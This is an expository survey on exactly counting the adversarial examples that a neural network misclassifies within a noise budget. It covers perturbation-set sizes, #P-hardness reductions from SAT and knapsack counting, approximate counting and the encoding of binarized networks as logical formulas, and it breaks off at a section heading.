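# Counting adversarial examples exactly: how many inputs within a noise budget a given network gets wrong

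## What is being counted

A classifier is a program that assigns each input, such as an image, to one of a fixed list of classes. Most image classifiers today are neural networks, and a change that a person would barely notice can make a neural network switch to another class. The altered image is called an adversarial example. *A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples* (2019) credits the first description to a 2013 paper by Christian Szegedy and others. The large literature that followed has mostly been about generating such inputs faster, exploiting them and defending against them.

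A smaller body of work counts adversarial examples. Researchers take one trained network, one input and a limit on how far the input may change, and compute how many of the inputs within that limit the network assigns to a different class. They call this quantitative verification, to distinguish it from qualitative verification, which checks only whether such an input exists.

The noise budget limits how much an input may change. It is specified by a measure of distance and a number, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats both as part of the specification. For an input made of bits, the natural measure is the number of flipped bits (the Hamming distance), and the budget is a whole number k. For images with grey or colour values, the usual measure is the largest change to any single value, and the budget is a distance ε. *FocusBranch* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) limits the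 number of pixels that change, whatever their new values. The perturbation set of a given input contains every input within its noise budget, including the given input itself.

Write f for the network, x for the given input and d for the distance. The adversarial count is

N(f, x, k) = |{x′ : d(x, x′) ≤ k and f(x′) ≠ f(x)}|

where the outer bars mean "the number of elements in". The adversarial fraction is N divided by the size of the perturbation set. Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023), in *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, call the same ratio the violation rate and define it for any safety property, so that it also covers networks that choose actions.

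The formula uses the network's answer on x as the reference class, whereas *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) measures attacks against the correct class. The two definitions agree when the network classifies x correctly. If the network misclassifies x, the correct-class definition counts x and every neighbour with the same wrong answer as adversarial.

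### Existence, distance, number

Most work on adversarial examples answers one of two questions other than how many there are. One is whether any exist within the budget, which programs called verifiers try to decide. Verifiers compete every year, and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a verifier scores ten points for proving that a property holds, ten for a valid counterexample, and minus 150 for a wrong result. One counterexample earns full marks, so finding more does not raise the score.

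The other common question is how far away the nearest adversarial example lies. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) measures this with minimum-norm attacks, which search for the smallest change that makes the network wrong, and plots the share of test images the network still classifies correctly as the budget grows. For networks that take bits as input, *BDD4BNN* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) computes the largest Hamming distance within which the network keeps its answer.

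Papers in both lines report percentages of test images, which are easy to mistake for adversarial fractions. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that have no adversarial example within the budget. Researchers usually estimate it by running strong attacks and counting the images on which the attacks fail. *Truth-Table Net* (Benamira, Peyrin and Hooi, 2022) instead reports verified accuracy, which counts the images for which a proof rules out adversarial examples within the budget. Both measures record only a yes or a no for each image, so an image with one adversarial neighbour counts the same as an image with ten million.

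An invented example shows how the three questions differ. Take an input of five bits, all zero, with k = 2. The perturbation set has 16 members: the original, five inputs with one bit on and ten with two bits on. Network A adds the first two bits, subtracts the other three, subtracts 2, and outputs class 1 if the result is zero or more, otherwise class 0. Network B adds all five bits, subtracts 2, and applies the same rule. Both networks put the original and every one-bit input in class 0, and both have an adversarial example at distance two. But A misclassifies only the input with exactly the first two bits on, which is 1/16 of the set, while B misclassifies all ten two-bit inputs, or 10/16.

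Which of two networks is more robust can also depend on whether one cares more about the distance to the nearest adversarial example or the number of them. Network C computes the first bit minus the other four, minus 1. Its only adversarial example has just the first bit on. That input is one flip away, nearer than any that fools B, but C has a count of 1 and B has a count of 10.

### Why the inputs must be finite

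When inputs can take any real value, the number that a network misclassifies is nearly always zero or infinite, so the count has to be taken over a finite set of inputs. If the network misclassifies a point by any margin, it also misclassifies every point close enough to it, and there are infinitely many of those.

Inputs made of bits form a finite set. So do ordinary digital images, which have 256 possible values per pixel and colour, so a grid with a step of one grey level contains exactly the images that can occur. Zhang and colleagues similarly distinguish quantized networks, which compute with fixed-point numbers of limited precision and have a discrete state space, from real-valued networks, which have a continuous one.

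Counting real-valued inputs, such as sensor readings, requires choosing a grid. Marzari and colleagues assume the finest grid the machine can represent and argue that this is not a limitation in practice. Their worked example has two inputs between 0 and 1, limited to two decimals, which gives 101 × 101 = 10,201 points, of which 8,951 (87.7%) violate the property. With three decimals the same square has 1,002,001 points, so the number of violations would grow about a hundredfold while the fraction should hardly change. Fractions are therefore roughly comparable across grids but counts are not, and the fractions differ because of points so close to the boundary that rounding decides their class.

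### How large the perturbation sets are

The number of ways to flip exactly i bits of an n-bit input is the binomial coefficient C(n, i), so the perturbation set for up to k flips has C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, k) members. With 100 bits and k = 3, that is 1 + 100 + 4,950 + 161,700 = 166,751. A program can try them all, and for a small network this is fast. The times below assume a million inputs per second.

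| Input | Noise budget | Size of perturbation set | Time to try all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 bits | k = 3 | 166,751 | 0.2 seconds |
| 100 bits | k = 5 | 79,375,496 | 79 seconds |
| 100 bits | k = 7 | 17,278,988,696 | 4.8 hours |
| 100 bits | k = 10 | about 1.9 × 10^13 | 225 days |
| 784 bits (28 × 28) | k = 5 | about 2.5 × 10^12 | 28 days |
| 784 bits (28 × 28) | k = 6 | about 3.2 × 10^14 | 10 years |

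The work splits perfectly across machines, but adding machines raises the feasible noise budget only slightly. For a 784-bit input, going from five flips to six multiplies the number of inputs to check by about 130, so a thousand machines can handle only one more flip than a single machine in the same time.

Within this range, enumeration is a serious competitor, though the literature has not always treated it as one. *Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And Its Security Applications* (Baluta, Shen and colleagues, 2019) describes the inputs within k flips as too many to check one by one, but its robustness experiments used images of 10 × 10 black-or-white pixels with at most five flips, which is the 79-second row. The largest network had 51,410 parameters. At one bit each, these fit in roughly 800 machine words, so a single processor core could plausibly check a million inputs per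 second. Even at a hundredth of that speed, the job would take a little over two hours. The paper's own tool, which estimates counts, hit its 24-hour limit on 17 of 30 images for that network at five flips. Enumeration is impractical for other tasks in the same paper, where the input spaces had 2^66 and 2^96 members.

Greyscale images have too many possible perturbations to check one by one, even when only a few pixels change. Deng and colleagues put the number of ways to choose five pixels in a 28 × 28 image at about 2.4 × 10^12. If each chosen pixel can then take any of 255 other values, there are about 2.6 × 10^24 images. The number is far larger when every pixel may change. If each pixel can stay the same or move up or down by one grey level, a change too small to see, the perturbation set has up to 3^784 members, about 10^374. The set is smaller when some pixels are black, because they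 cannot get darker, but even an entirely black image leaves 2^784 members, about 10^236.

CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs, has 3,072 values per image, and a common budget lets each value change by up to 8 steps out of 255 in either direction. That gives 17 options per value and up to 17^3072 inputs, about 10^3780. Clipping at the ends of the pixel range can lower that exponent by hundreds but still leaves far too many inputs to check one by one. On grey images, exhaustive search is feasible only for small patches. A 5 × 5 patch whose pixels can each move one grey level up or down has 3^25 variants, which would take about ten days to check at the speed assumed above.

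### Most of the set lies at the edge

Of the 79,375,496 inputs within five bit flips of a 100-bit input, 75,287,520 (95%) differ from it in exactly five bits, and only 100 (about one in 800,000) differ in exactly one. This concentration at the limit is more extreme for pixel values. Ignoring clipping, only about one in 10^167 of the inputs within 8/255 of a CIFAR-10 image has no value changed by the full 8/255, and in a typical one, about 2,900 of the 3,072 values differ from the original.

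An adversarial count mostly describes how a network behaves under the largest changes the budget allows. Suppose a network with 100-bit inputs fails on every single-bit flip and on nothing else. With a budget of five flips (k = 5), its count is 100. A second network that is right on everything up to four flips but wrong on one in a hundred of the five-flip inputs has a count of about 753,000. The first network's count is about 7,500 times lower, even though flipping any one bit makes it fail.

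Real data show the same pattern. For a network with one hidden layer of 100 neurons, Baluta and colleagues report an average of 561 adversarial inputs for up to two bit flips, 26,631 for three, 685,415 for four and 16,765,457 for five. The last three counts match the paper's percentages only if they cover exactly three, four and five flips (26,631 is 16.47% of 161,700, the number of ways to flip three bits). If so, the five-flip inputs make up 96% of the total up to five, and the share of inputs that fool the network rises from 11% at up to two flips to 22% at five. The counts are averages over 30 images and estimates with a proven tolerance, but no plausible error would change the pattern.

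A simple remedy is to report the counts at k = 1, 2, 3 and 4 as well as at k = 5. Subtracting neighbouring counts then gives the number at each exact distance.

### What people want a count for

The usual motive is that existence has stopped being informative. Yang, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks*, argue that training is statistical, so one should expect some adversarial inputs in any network, and that their prevalence is what supports a conclusion. (Whether an attacker, who needs only one, cares about prevalence is disputed.)

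The most commonly mentioned use of a count is ranking networks. Marzari and colleagues point out that a verifier cannot rank two networks once it has found a violation in both, as with networks A and B above, but a count can. The ranking is only as good as the choice of noise budget, for the reason just given. Marzari and colleagues also suggest reducing the count during training, and keeping a list of the violating inputs so that a safeguard can block the network's action on them. A list is much more demanding than a count because every input must be stored, and while a disk can hold sixteen million inputs, it cannot hold 10^300.

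A second use of the adversarial fraction is as a probability of error. Baluta and colleagues state that this holds when all inputs in the set are equally likely, and they leave weighted counts to future work. Equal likelihood is a strong assumption. A faulty channel that flips each of 100 bits independently with probability 1% produces exactly one flip 37% of the time and exactly five flips 0.3% of the time, while a uniform draw from the k = 5 set gives five flips 95% of the time. The adversarial fraction would therefore predict errors on that channel poorly. Exact counts at each distance would predict them better, since they can be reweighted to match the channel.

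Counting can also test how well a defence works. Baluta and colleagues retrained their four networks on adversarial examples, using two methods and keeping a version from each of two stages of training, which gave 16 hardened networks. They estimated that 11 of these had more adversarial inputs within two flips than the original network they came from. This is a reason to doubt the defences, though some of the differences are small (615 against 561) and the estimates have a tolerance of a factor of 1.8. Each image has only 5,051 perturbations within two flips, so trying them all would have given the exact count for that image in milliseconds.

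### Formulas, solvers and two kinds of network

When there are too many inputs to enumerate, most exact methods translate the question into logic. Each input bit is a Boolean variable, which is either true or false. A literal is a variable or its negation, a clause is an OR of literals, and a formula in conjunctive normal form (CNF) is an AND of clauses.

Network B from the invented case fits this form. It outputs class 1 when at least two of the five bits are on. Equivalently, any four bits must include at least one that is on, which takes five clauses of four literals each. The noise budget allows at most two bits on, so any three bits must include at least one that is off, which takes ten more clauses of three literals each. An assignment of the five bits that satisfies all 15 clauses is an adversarial example for B.

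A SAT solver finds one satisfying assignment or proves that none exists. Here it might return the input with the first and third bits on. Model counting (#SAT) computes the number of satisfying assignments, which is 10 for this formula. For network A, five single-literal clauses (first bit on, second bit on, the other three off) replace the five long clauses, and the count is 1.

A cardinality constraint requires at least, or at most, a given number of variables to be true. Writing one out directly soon becomes impractical. "At most five of 100 bits" would need 1,192,052,400 clauses, one for every choice of six bits. Practical translations add helper variables to keep the formula short. One input might then appear several times with different helper values, so the counter must count only distinct settings of the input bits, which is called projected model counting.

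Networks A, B and C are each a single neuron of a binarized neural network (BNN), a network whose weights and neuron outputs take only two values. Yang and colleagues write a neuron as a Boolean output that is true exactly when the sum of its inputs, each weighted by +1 or −1, plus an integer bias is at least zero. Subtracting a bit is the same as adding its negation and subtracting 1, so the neuron is true exactly when at least a certain number of literals (inputs or their negations) are true. This is called a cardinality constraint. Combining the constraints of all the neurons gives a formula that matches the network exactly, without rounding. This is why so much of the work on exact counts concerns BNNs, although few people would otherwise choose them for a demanding task.

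A ReLU network is the more common kind. Its weights are real numbers, and each hidden unit computes max(0, s), where s is the weighted sum of its inputs. In a small example from Marzari and colleagues, the input (1, 0) gives weighted sums of 5 and −1, so the hidden units output 5 and 0, and the network outputs −5. Because the intermediate values are real numbers rather than bits, the network can't be converted to a formula as directly as a binarized one. Binarizing the network before counting can give the wrong count, because, as Marzari and colleagues note, an input that violates a property in the real-valued network may not violate it in the binarized version, and vice versa.

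## Why counting is harder than finding one attack

Anyone can verify an adversarial example by running the network once on the changed input, comparing the answer with the reference class and counting the flipped bits. This takes a fraction of a second, even if finding the example took a week.

Nothing comparable exists for a count. Suppose someone claims that a network gets exactly 56 of the 176 inputs in a perturbation set wrong. Running the network on those 56 inputs can show that it gets at least 56 wrong. Showing that the count is exactly 56 also requires showing that the network gets the other 120 right. That is easy for a set of 176 inputs, but impractical for a set of 10^13 without some shortcut.

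### NP and #P

Complexity theory makes this difference precise. It compares an algorithm's running time with the length of the problem's description, here the network, the original input and the noise budget. An algorithm counts as efficient, or polynomial-time, if its running time stays below some fixed power of that length.

NP is the class of yes/no problems in which every "yes" has a short proof that an efficient program can check. "Does this network have an adversarial example within k flips?" belongs to NP because the example is the proof. The hardest problems in NP are called NP-complete, and an efficient algorithm for any of them would give an efficient algorithm for every problem in NP. Deciding whether a CNF formula has a satisfying assignment is the standard example, and nobody has found an efficient algorithm for it.

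The class #P (pronounced "sharp P"), which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1979, contains the counting versions of NP problems. The task is to count the proofs that an efficient checker would accept. For a network with bits as inputs, each proof is an altered input, and the checker runs the network once and counts the flipped bits. The number of proofs it accepts is therefore the adversarial count. A #P-complete problem is one of the hardest in #P.

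Counting solutions is at least as hard as deciding whether one exists, because a nonzero count means one does. It can be much harder. A 2-SAT formula is a CNF formula with two literals in each clause, and efficient algorithms find a satisfying assignment whenever one exists. But Valiant proved in 1979 that counting the satisfying assignments is #P-complete, even for formulas without negations, which can always be satisfied by making every variable true.

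The same gap appears in networks. Suppose a network outputs 1 exactly when all clauses of such a formula hold, and an attacker may flip any number of bits in the all-zero input. Finding one attack is easy, because flipping every bit fools the network whatever the formula. But the number of adversarial examples equals the number of satisfying assignments, which nobody knows how to compute efficiently.

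Seinosuke Toda proved in 1989 that an efficient algorithm with access to an exact counter for a #P-complete problem could solve every problem in the polynomial hierarchy, a series of classes that extends NP to questions alternating "there is" and "for all" a fixed number of times. One such question is whether there is a backdoor trigger that makes a network choose the attacker's class on every input that carries it. Wurm (2026) proved in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* that this question is complete for the hierarchy's second level when the trigger's values come from a finite set and the network uses ReLU units. An efficient algorithm with access to an exact counter could therefore answer it, but one with access only to a robustness verifier could not, unless the hierarchy collapses to a lower level, which few theorists expect.

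Toda's theorem also gives reason to doubt that counts have short proofs. If every correct count had a short proof that an efficient program could check, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse into NP.

### One neuron with equal weights

Counting is sometimes easy, as it is for a single binarized neuron with ten input bits. The neuron fires when at least six bits agree with their weights. In the original input seven agree, so the neuron fires, and an attack has to stop it from firing. The noise budget is k = 3.

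Flipping an agreeing bit removes one agreement, and flipping a disagreeing bit adds one. If an attacker flips *a* agreeing bits and *b* disagreeing bits, 7 − *a* + *b* bits agree afterwards, and the neuron stops firing when *a* − *b* is at least 2. With at most three flips, this requires *a* = 2 or *a* = 3, with *b* = 0. There are C(7, 2) = 21 ways to choose two agreeing bits and C(7, 3) = 35 ways to choose three, so the adversarial count is 56. The perturbation set has 1 + 10 + 45 + 120 = 176 members, so the adversarial fraction is about 32%.

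At k = 4, successful attacks can include a disagreeing bit for the first time. The attacker can also flip four agreeing bits (35 ways), or three agreeing bits and one disagreeing bit (35 × 3 = 105 ways), which raises the count to 196 out of 386.

In general, if A of the n bits agree, the count is the sum of C(A, a) × C(n − A, b) over all pairs a and b that stay within the budget and remove enough agreements. For k = 20, the sum has at most 231 terms, however long the input. No search is necessary because all agreeing bits are interchangeable.

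### One neuron with unequal weights

Another neuron gives its five input bits different weights, so flipping them lowers its score by 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 respectively. Its answer changes once the score has fallen by at least 7. The attacker may flip two bits.

Finding an attack is still easy. Flipping the bits with the largest drops first gives 5 + 4 = 9, which is enough. This greedy choice finds an attack whenever one exists, because if the k largest drops add up to too little, so does every other set of k drops.

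The greedy choice does not give the number of attacks. Of the 16 sets of at most two bits, four reach a total of 7: the pairs with drops 5 and 4, 5 and 3, 5 and 2, and 4 and 3. Listing the sets is practical for five bits, but a dynamic program works better for hundreds. For each number of flips j up to k, and each total drop s, it stores how many sets of j bits lower the score by s. All totals of 7 or more share one cell, since the excess makes no difference. When the program adds a bit with drop d, each set of j − 1 bits already counted with total s yields a new set of j bits with total s + d.

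| Drop of the new bit | New pairs, by total drop | Pairs so far that reach 7 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | none | 0 |
| 4 | 9 | 1 |
| 3 | 8, 7 | 3 |
| 2 | 7, 6, 5 | 4 |
| 1 | 6, 5, 4, 3 | 4 |

For n input bits and k flips, the program performs about n × k × T additions, where T is the drop in score that an attack needs. It starts with the bits whose flips would raise the score, and their negative totals make the table somewhat wider. For a neuron with 784 input bits, five flips and whole-number drops of at most 255 per flip, no total exceeds 1,275, so the program needs about five million additions instead of a search through 2.5 × 10^12 inputs.

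The running time has a factor of T, which doubles with each binary digit added to the weights, even though the extra digit barely lengthens the description of the neuron. With 32-bit weights, the table can have billions of columns. The running time is polynomial in the values of the numbers but exponential in their number of digits, so it does not count as efficient in the sense above.

Counting the attacks on this neuron is a form of the knapsack-counting problem, which is to count the sets of weighted items that fit in a bag of limited capacity. If the attacker may flip any of the five bits, the sets of flips that fail to fool the neuron are those with a total weight of at most 6, the same sets that would fit in a bag of capacity 6. There are 13 of them, and the other 19 of the 32 sets are attacks. Knapsack counting is #P-complete, so counting adversarial examples exactly is #P-hard (at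 least as hard as any problem in #P) even for a single neuron, provided that its weights can be long numbers.

Approximate counting takes much less computation here. Ben Morris and Alistair Sinclair gave the first efficient randomized scheme for knapsack counting in 1999, using a random walk over the sets that fit. In 2003 Martin Dyer found a simpler one, which rounds the weights down so coarsely that the dynamic program needs only about n² columns. The rounding means the program also counts some sets that don't fit, but the total is never more than n + 1 times the true number. The program can then draw random sets from the table and measure what share of them fit to estimate the true number. In 2011 Parikshit Gopalan and others published an efficient scheme that uses no randomness.

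These schemes estimate the number of sets that fit in the knapsack, but the attacks are the sets that do not fit. The schemes still work when the budget allows every bit to flip. In the example, the drops add up to 15, so the drops of the flipped bits total at least 7 exactly when those of the remaining bits total at most 8. The number of attacks is therefore also a knapsack count. A smaller budget adds a limit on how many bits can flip, and handling this second constraint takes more care.

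### Networks that encode formulas

Neither trick works on a full network. Flipping one bit changes the scores of all the neurons in the first hidden layer, and a flip that helps the attacker at one neuron may hurt at another, so the flips can't be ranked by how much they lower a single score. A dynamic program would need a column for every combination of the neurons' scores.

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, gave a proof that finding a single violation is already NP-complete for ReLU networks. They turn any formula with three literals per clause into a network that reaches a certain output only if the formula is satisfiable. A smaller formula is enough to show how this works:

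(a OR b) AND (NOT a OR c)

Give the network one hidden unit for each clause, built so that it outputs 1 when the clause fails and 0 when the clause holds:

u₁ = max(0, 1 − a − b)

u₂ = max(0, a − c)

y = 2 − u₁ − u₂

When every input is 0 or 1, y is the number of satisfied clauses. The network answers class 1 if y is at least 2 and class 0 otherwise.

| a b c | u₁ | u₂ | y | Class | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
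| 0 0 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | false |
| 0 0 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | false |
| 0 1 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | true |
| 0 1 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | true |
| 1 0 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | false |
| 1 0 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | true |
| 1 1 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | false |
| 1 1 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | true |

With 0 0 0 as the original input and k = 3, the reference class is 0 and the four adversarial examples are exactly the four satisfying assignments. The same construction works for any CNF formula, with one hidden unit per clause. If the original input satisfies the formula, the adversarial examples are the assignments that do not satisfy it, and subtracting their number from 2^n gives the number that do. A program that efficiently computed exact adversarial counts could therefore efficiently count the satisfying assignments of any CNF formula, which is a #P-complete problem.

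Baluta and colleagues published the corresponding proof for binarized networks, where inputs and neuron outputs are +1 or −1. They build one neuron for each clause and one more that fires only if all the clause neurons fire. The printed construction has two small errors. First, a clause neuron with m literals fires if the sum of its weighted inputs, plus m, is at least 0. The weighted inputs never sum to less than −m, so the neuron always fires; the result should have to be greater than 0. Second, every occurrence of a literal gets its own input. For the formula above, the two occurrences of a would have separate inputs, and the network would accept 3 × 3 = 9 inputs, while the formula has 4 satisfying assignments. The counts match if both neurons share one input for a, or if the property requires the copies to be equal. With these repairs, the construction proves that exact counting for binarized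 networks is #P-hard.

Marzari and colleagues proved in *The #DNN-Verification Problem* that counting violations is #P-complete for ReLU networks. They reuse the 2017 construction but restrict the inputs to 0 and 1, so satisfying assignments and violating inputs correspond one to one. This proves that the problem is #P-hard. It is also in #P, because a violating input can be checked by running the network once.

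Networks of this kind are useful for testing verifiers, since their correct answers follow from the formula. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) includes a category called "SAT ReLU Networks" in its benchmark for software verifiers, with 48 safe and 48 unsafe cases whose verdicts are known by construction. Networks built from formulas with a known number of satisfying assignments could test an exact counter in the same way.

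All these reductions let the attacker flip as many bits as the formula has variables. For a fixed budget such as k = 5, an n-bit input has at most (n + 1)^5 perturbations, so checking them all takes time polynomial in n. The hardness theorems therefore do not cover tables of counts at k = 1 to 5, where the only obstacle is a large power of n. They do apply once k grows with the input. For example, the input for a formula with m variables can be padded to m² bits, with the network rejecting any input in which a padding bit has changed. The count is still the number of satisfying assignments, but k is the square root of the input's length.

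### Where a yes/no proof loses the count

The reduction in an NP-completeness proof only has to preserve the yes-or-no answer. It may turn one solution into several, or several into one, which changes the count. For this reason, Marzari and colleagues point out that the counting version of an NP-complete problem need not be #P-complete, and that their own theorem depends on a one-to-one match between solutions.

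A standard trick for shortening clauses can change the number of solutions. It replaces the clause (p OR q) with (p OR h) AND (h′ OR q), where h is a helper variable and h′ is its negation. The new formula is satisfiable exactly when the old one is, but it has four satisfying assignments instead of three, because h can take either value when p and q are both true and only one value otherwise. Since only one of the three original solutions doubles, no fixed correction factor recovers the original count for formulas in general. Projected model counting avoids the problem by counting only the distinct assignments to p and q that appear in solutions.

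The count also depends on what the checker accepts as a proof. For ReLU networks, a proof can either name a bad input or list which hidden units output a positive number. Once that pattern is fixed, the network is a linear function, and linear programming finds a bad input with that pattern or shows that there is none. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, use proofs of this second kind to show that the yes/no problem is in NP. Both kinds of proof give the same yes/no answer but different counts. In the example network, all four adversarial inputs leave both hidden units at 0, so counting inputs gives four and counting patterns gives one.

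### Real inputs: grids and volumes

The count of four also depends on the inputs being 0 or 1. On a finer grid, inputs no longer match assignments one to one. For example, the single clause (a OR b OR c) has seven satisfying assignments. If each input can be 0, ½ or 1, the hidden unit max(0, 1 − a − b − c) outputs 0 whenever the three values add up to at least 1, which happens at 23 of the 27 grid points. The yes/no proof still works, but the count no longer equals the number of satisfying assignments, as the reduction requires.

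Katz and colleagues tried to confine real inputs to values near 0 and 1 by adding a part to the network that computes max(0, ε − x) + max(0, x − 1 + ε), where ε is a very small number. They required its output to be between 0 and ε. Sälzer and Lange noticed that every x between 0 and 1 meets this condition, so it excludes nothing. Their replacement uses two ReLU units to compute |x − ½|, which equals ½ at x = 0 and x = 1 and is smaller in between. If the network adds these terms for all n inputs and subtracts the outputs of the clause units, the result equals n/2 only at the satisfying assignments.

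With this repair, the single clause has seven violating inputs on any grid that contains 0 and 1, and also among all real inputs between 0 and 1, a rare case of a finite, non-zero count over real numbers. However, the output never exceeds n/2, so the violating inputs have no margin and a rounding error in one weight can change the count. Wurm uses a more robust network, in which no real input scores higher than the 0/1 input to which it rounds. That is enough for yes/no questions, but not for counting. For the clause (a OR b), the input a = 1, b = ½ also reaches the full score, so the count on a finer grid is again too high.

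Membership in #P requires a finite grid of inputs. The checker must read the whole proof in polynomial time, so each input can have only a limited number of digits. Sälzer and Lange proved that if a ReLU network has any violating real input, it has one with a short description, which repaired a gap in the 2017 proof. This is enough for NP, where one short proof establishes a yes. But a count must include every violating input, and most real numbers have no short description.

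Without a grid, the natural quantity is the volume of the violating region. Suppose that two inputs can change by amounts u and v between 0 and 1, that the neuron's score falls by 2u + v, and that the neuron changes its answer when the fall exceeds 2. The attacks fill a triangle with an area of ¼. For n inputs with drops d₁ to dₙ and threshold T, the volume of the safe part is

1 / (n! · d₁ · … · dₙ) × Σ (−1)^|S| · max(0, T − d(S))^n

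where the sum runs over all subsets S of the inputs and d(S) is the total drop of a subset. For the example this gives (4 − 0 − 1 + 0)/4 = ¾. The formula has 2^n terms, one for each corner of the cube. Martin Dyer and Alan Frieze proved in 1988 that no essentially better exact method is likely, because computing the volume of a cube cut by a single plane is #P-hard. It is the continuous counterpart of knapsack counting.

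Sälzer and Lange show that deciding whether a violating real input exists takes polynomial time if the number of ReLU units is bounded. But computing the exact volume of such inputs is #P-hard even with no ReLU units.

### Noise in the weights

The networks in these proofs are artificial, with weights set to exact values such as 1 or ½. One might hope that the difficulty would disappear if the weights were slightly random, as trained weights are, because small random changes remove the bad cases for some algorithms.

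Adding random noise to a network's parameters does not make exact verification easy, at least for the yes/no question of whether any adversarial example exists within the budget. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) considers networks whose weights and biases are all perturbed by random noise and then rounded. It proves that no verifier that is always right can have a polynomial expected running time for every starting network, unless efficient randomized algorithms can solve all of NP. The result holds at a noise level of 2^−11, about 0.0005, and for networks with only one hidden layer.

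The proof starts from formulas with m clauses in which either some assignment satisfies every clause or no assignment satisfies more than nine tenths of them. Telling these two kinds apart is NP-hard. A network with four ReLU units per clause has a highest output of (m − u)/3, where u is the fewest clauses any assignment leaves false. A threshold halfway between the two cases is therefore at least m/60 from the highest output in either case. Noise moves the output by less than that, except with a probability of at most e^(−m/8).

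Soltanalian addresses only the yes/no question, but the same lower bound applies to exact counting. The gap shows up on inputs of 0 and 1, so an exact count of the violating 0/1 inputs would reveal which kind of formula the network was built from. The proof does not show that counting under noise is #P-hard. Even before noise is added, the inputs above the threshold include every assignment that leaves fewer than one clause in twenty false, so they no longer match the satisfying assignments one to one. The theorem concerns the worst-case starting network, and Soltanalian does not claim that typical trained networks are hard to verify.

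Wurm also classifies only yes/no questions, apart from a remark that measuring how much a network's output leaks would be a counting problem. One of these questions is whether some fault in the stored weights, within given tolerances, and some input can together drive the network into an unsafe output. That problem probably lies outside NP, because the unknown weights multiply the activations, which makes the constraints nonlinear.

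### Exact and approximate counts

A rough estimate of the adversarial fraction takes little computation. Running the network on about 26,500 random inputs from the perturbation set gives an error rate that is within one percentage point of the true fraction with 99% probability. The number of samples does not depend on the network or on the size of the set. But if the true fraction is one in a billion, the sample will almost certainly contain no adversarial examples, so the estimate is useless.

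The stronger (τ, δ) guarantee limits relative error. It requires the estimate to lie within a factor 1 + τ of the true count with probability at least 1 − δ. With that probability, the estimate is zero when the count is zero and positive otherwise, so any program that meets the guarantee also decides whether an adversarial example exists. Baluta and colleagues note that, for this reason, no efficient randomized scheme can provide the guarantee for binarized networks unless NP = RP. RP is the class of yes/no problems that an efficient randomized algorithm can solve without ever giving a false yes, while catching a true yes at least half the time. Most theorists believe RP is smaller than NP.

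The difficulty of finding an attack does not determine how hard it is to estimate the number of attacks. In the table, k = n means the attacker may flip every bit.

| Problem | Find one attack | Count exactly | Estimate within a chosen factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| One neuron, equal weights | efficient | efficient | efficient |
| One neuron, long weights, k = n | efficient | #P-complete | efficient |
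| Network for a 2-SAT formula without negations, k = n | efficient | #P-complete | not efficient unless NP = RP |
| Any network, k = n | NP-complete | #P-complete | not efficient unless NP = RP |

The row for networks built from 2-SAT formulas is surprising. Finding one attack on them is trivial because flipping all the bits always works, but computing even a rough relative estimate of the number of attacks is intractable in the worst case.

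Larry Stockmeyer in 1983, and Mark Jerrum, Valiant and Vijay Vazirani in 1986, showed that a randomized algorithm can estimate any #P count within a chosen factor using only polynomially many calls to a SAT solver. Modern approximate counters, including the one Baluta and colleagues use, are practical versions of this idea. Each call may take exponential time, so the result limits the number of calls but not how long each one takes.

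Polynomially many calls to a SAT solver are almost certainly not enough for an exact count, because if they were, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse by Toda's theorem. An exact counter therefore has to find large groups of inputs that it can count in one step, instead of only using a solver to find adversarial examples one at a time. For the neuron with equal weights, the binomial coefficients count such groups.

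## 2017 to 2019: networks written as logical formulas, and the first counts

Counting adversarial examples with logic requires a formula whose solutions are exactly the adversarial examples. *Verifying Properties of Binarized Deep Neural Networks* (Narodytska, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues, 2018), written in 2017, presents what they believe is the first exact translation of a deep network into a Boolean formula. Cheng, Nührenberg and Ruess independently produced another translation in 2017. Narodytska's group only asked whether an attack exists, but their translation also works for counting.

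### From a neuron to a threshold

The weights and outputs of a BNN are +1 or −1, but a trained neuron also contains several real numbers. The neuron first multiplies each input by its weight, adds up the results and adds a bias b. Then batch normalization, a rescaling that makes training more stable, subtracts a mean μ, divides by a spread σ, multiplies by α and adds γ. Finally, the neuron outputs +1 if the result is at least 0, and −1 otherwise.

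Baluta and colleagues work through a neuron with three inputs, all with weight +1, and b = −2, μ = −0.37, σ = 1, α = 0.8 and γ = 2. It outputs +1 when

0.8 × (x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2 + 0.37) + 2 ≥ 0

Moving the constants to the right gives x₁ + x₂ + x₃ ≥ −0.87. Three inputs of +1 or −1 can only add up to −3, −1, 1 or 3, so the condition holds exactly when at least two of them are +1. This replaces the real-valued constants with an exact logical condition. Any threshold greater than −1 and at most 1 would give the same neuron.

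In general, if m of the n inputs agree with their weights, the weighted sum is m − (n − m) = 2m − n. If the neuron's constants add up to a threshold C on the right-hand side, it outputs +1 exactly when m is at least (n + C)/2, rounded up. In the example, this is (3 − 0.87)/2 = 1.065, which rounds up to 2.

A negative α reverses the inequality, so the neuron outputs +1 when at most a certain number of inputs agree, or equivalently when at least a certain number disagree. The 2018 paper gives the right rounding for this case but then refers back to the unreversed inequality, an error that anyone implementing it should correct.

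The translation gives each input a Boolean variable that is true when the input is +1. An input's literal is its variable if the weight is +1, or the negation of that variable if the weight is −1. The neuron then becomes the statement that v is true if and only if at least c of the n literals are true.

### Writing "at least c" as clauses

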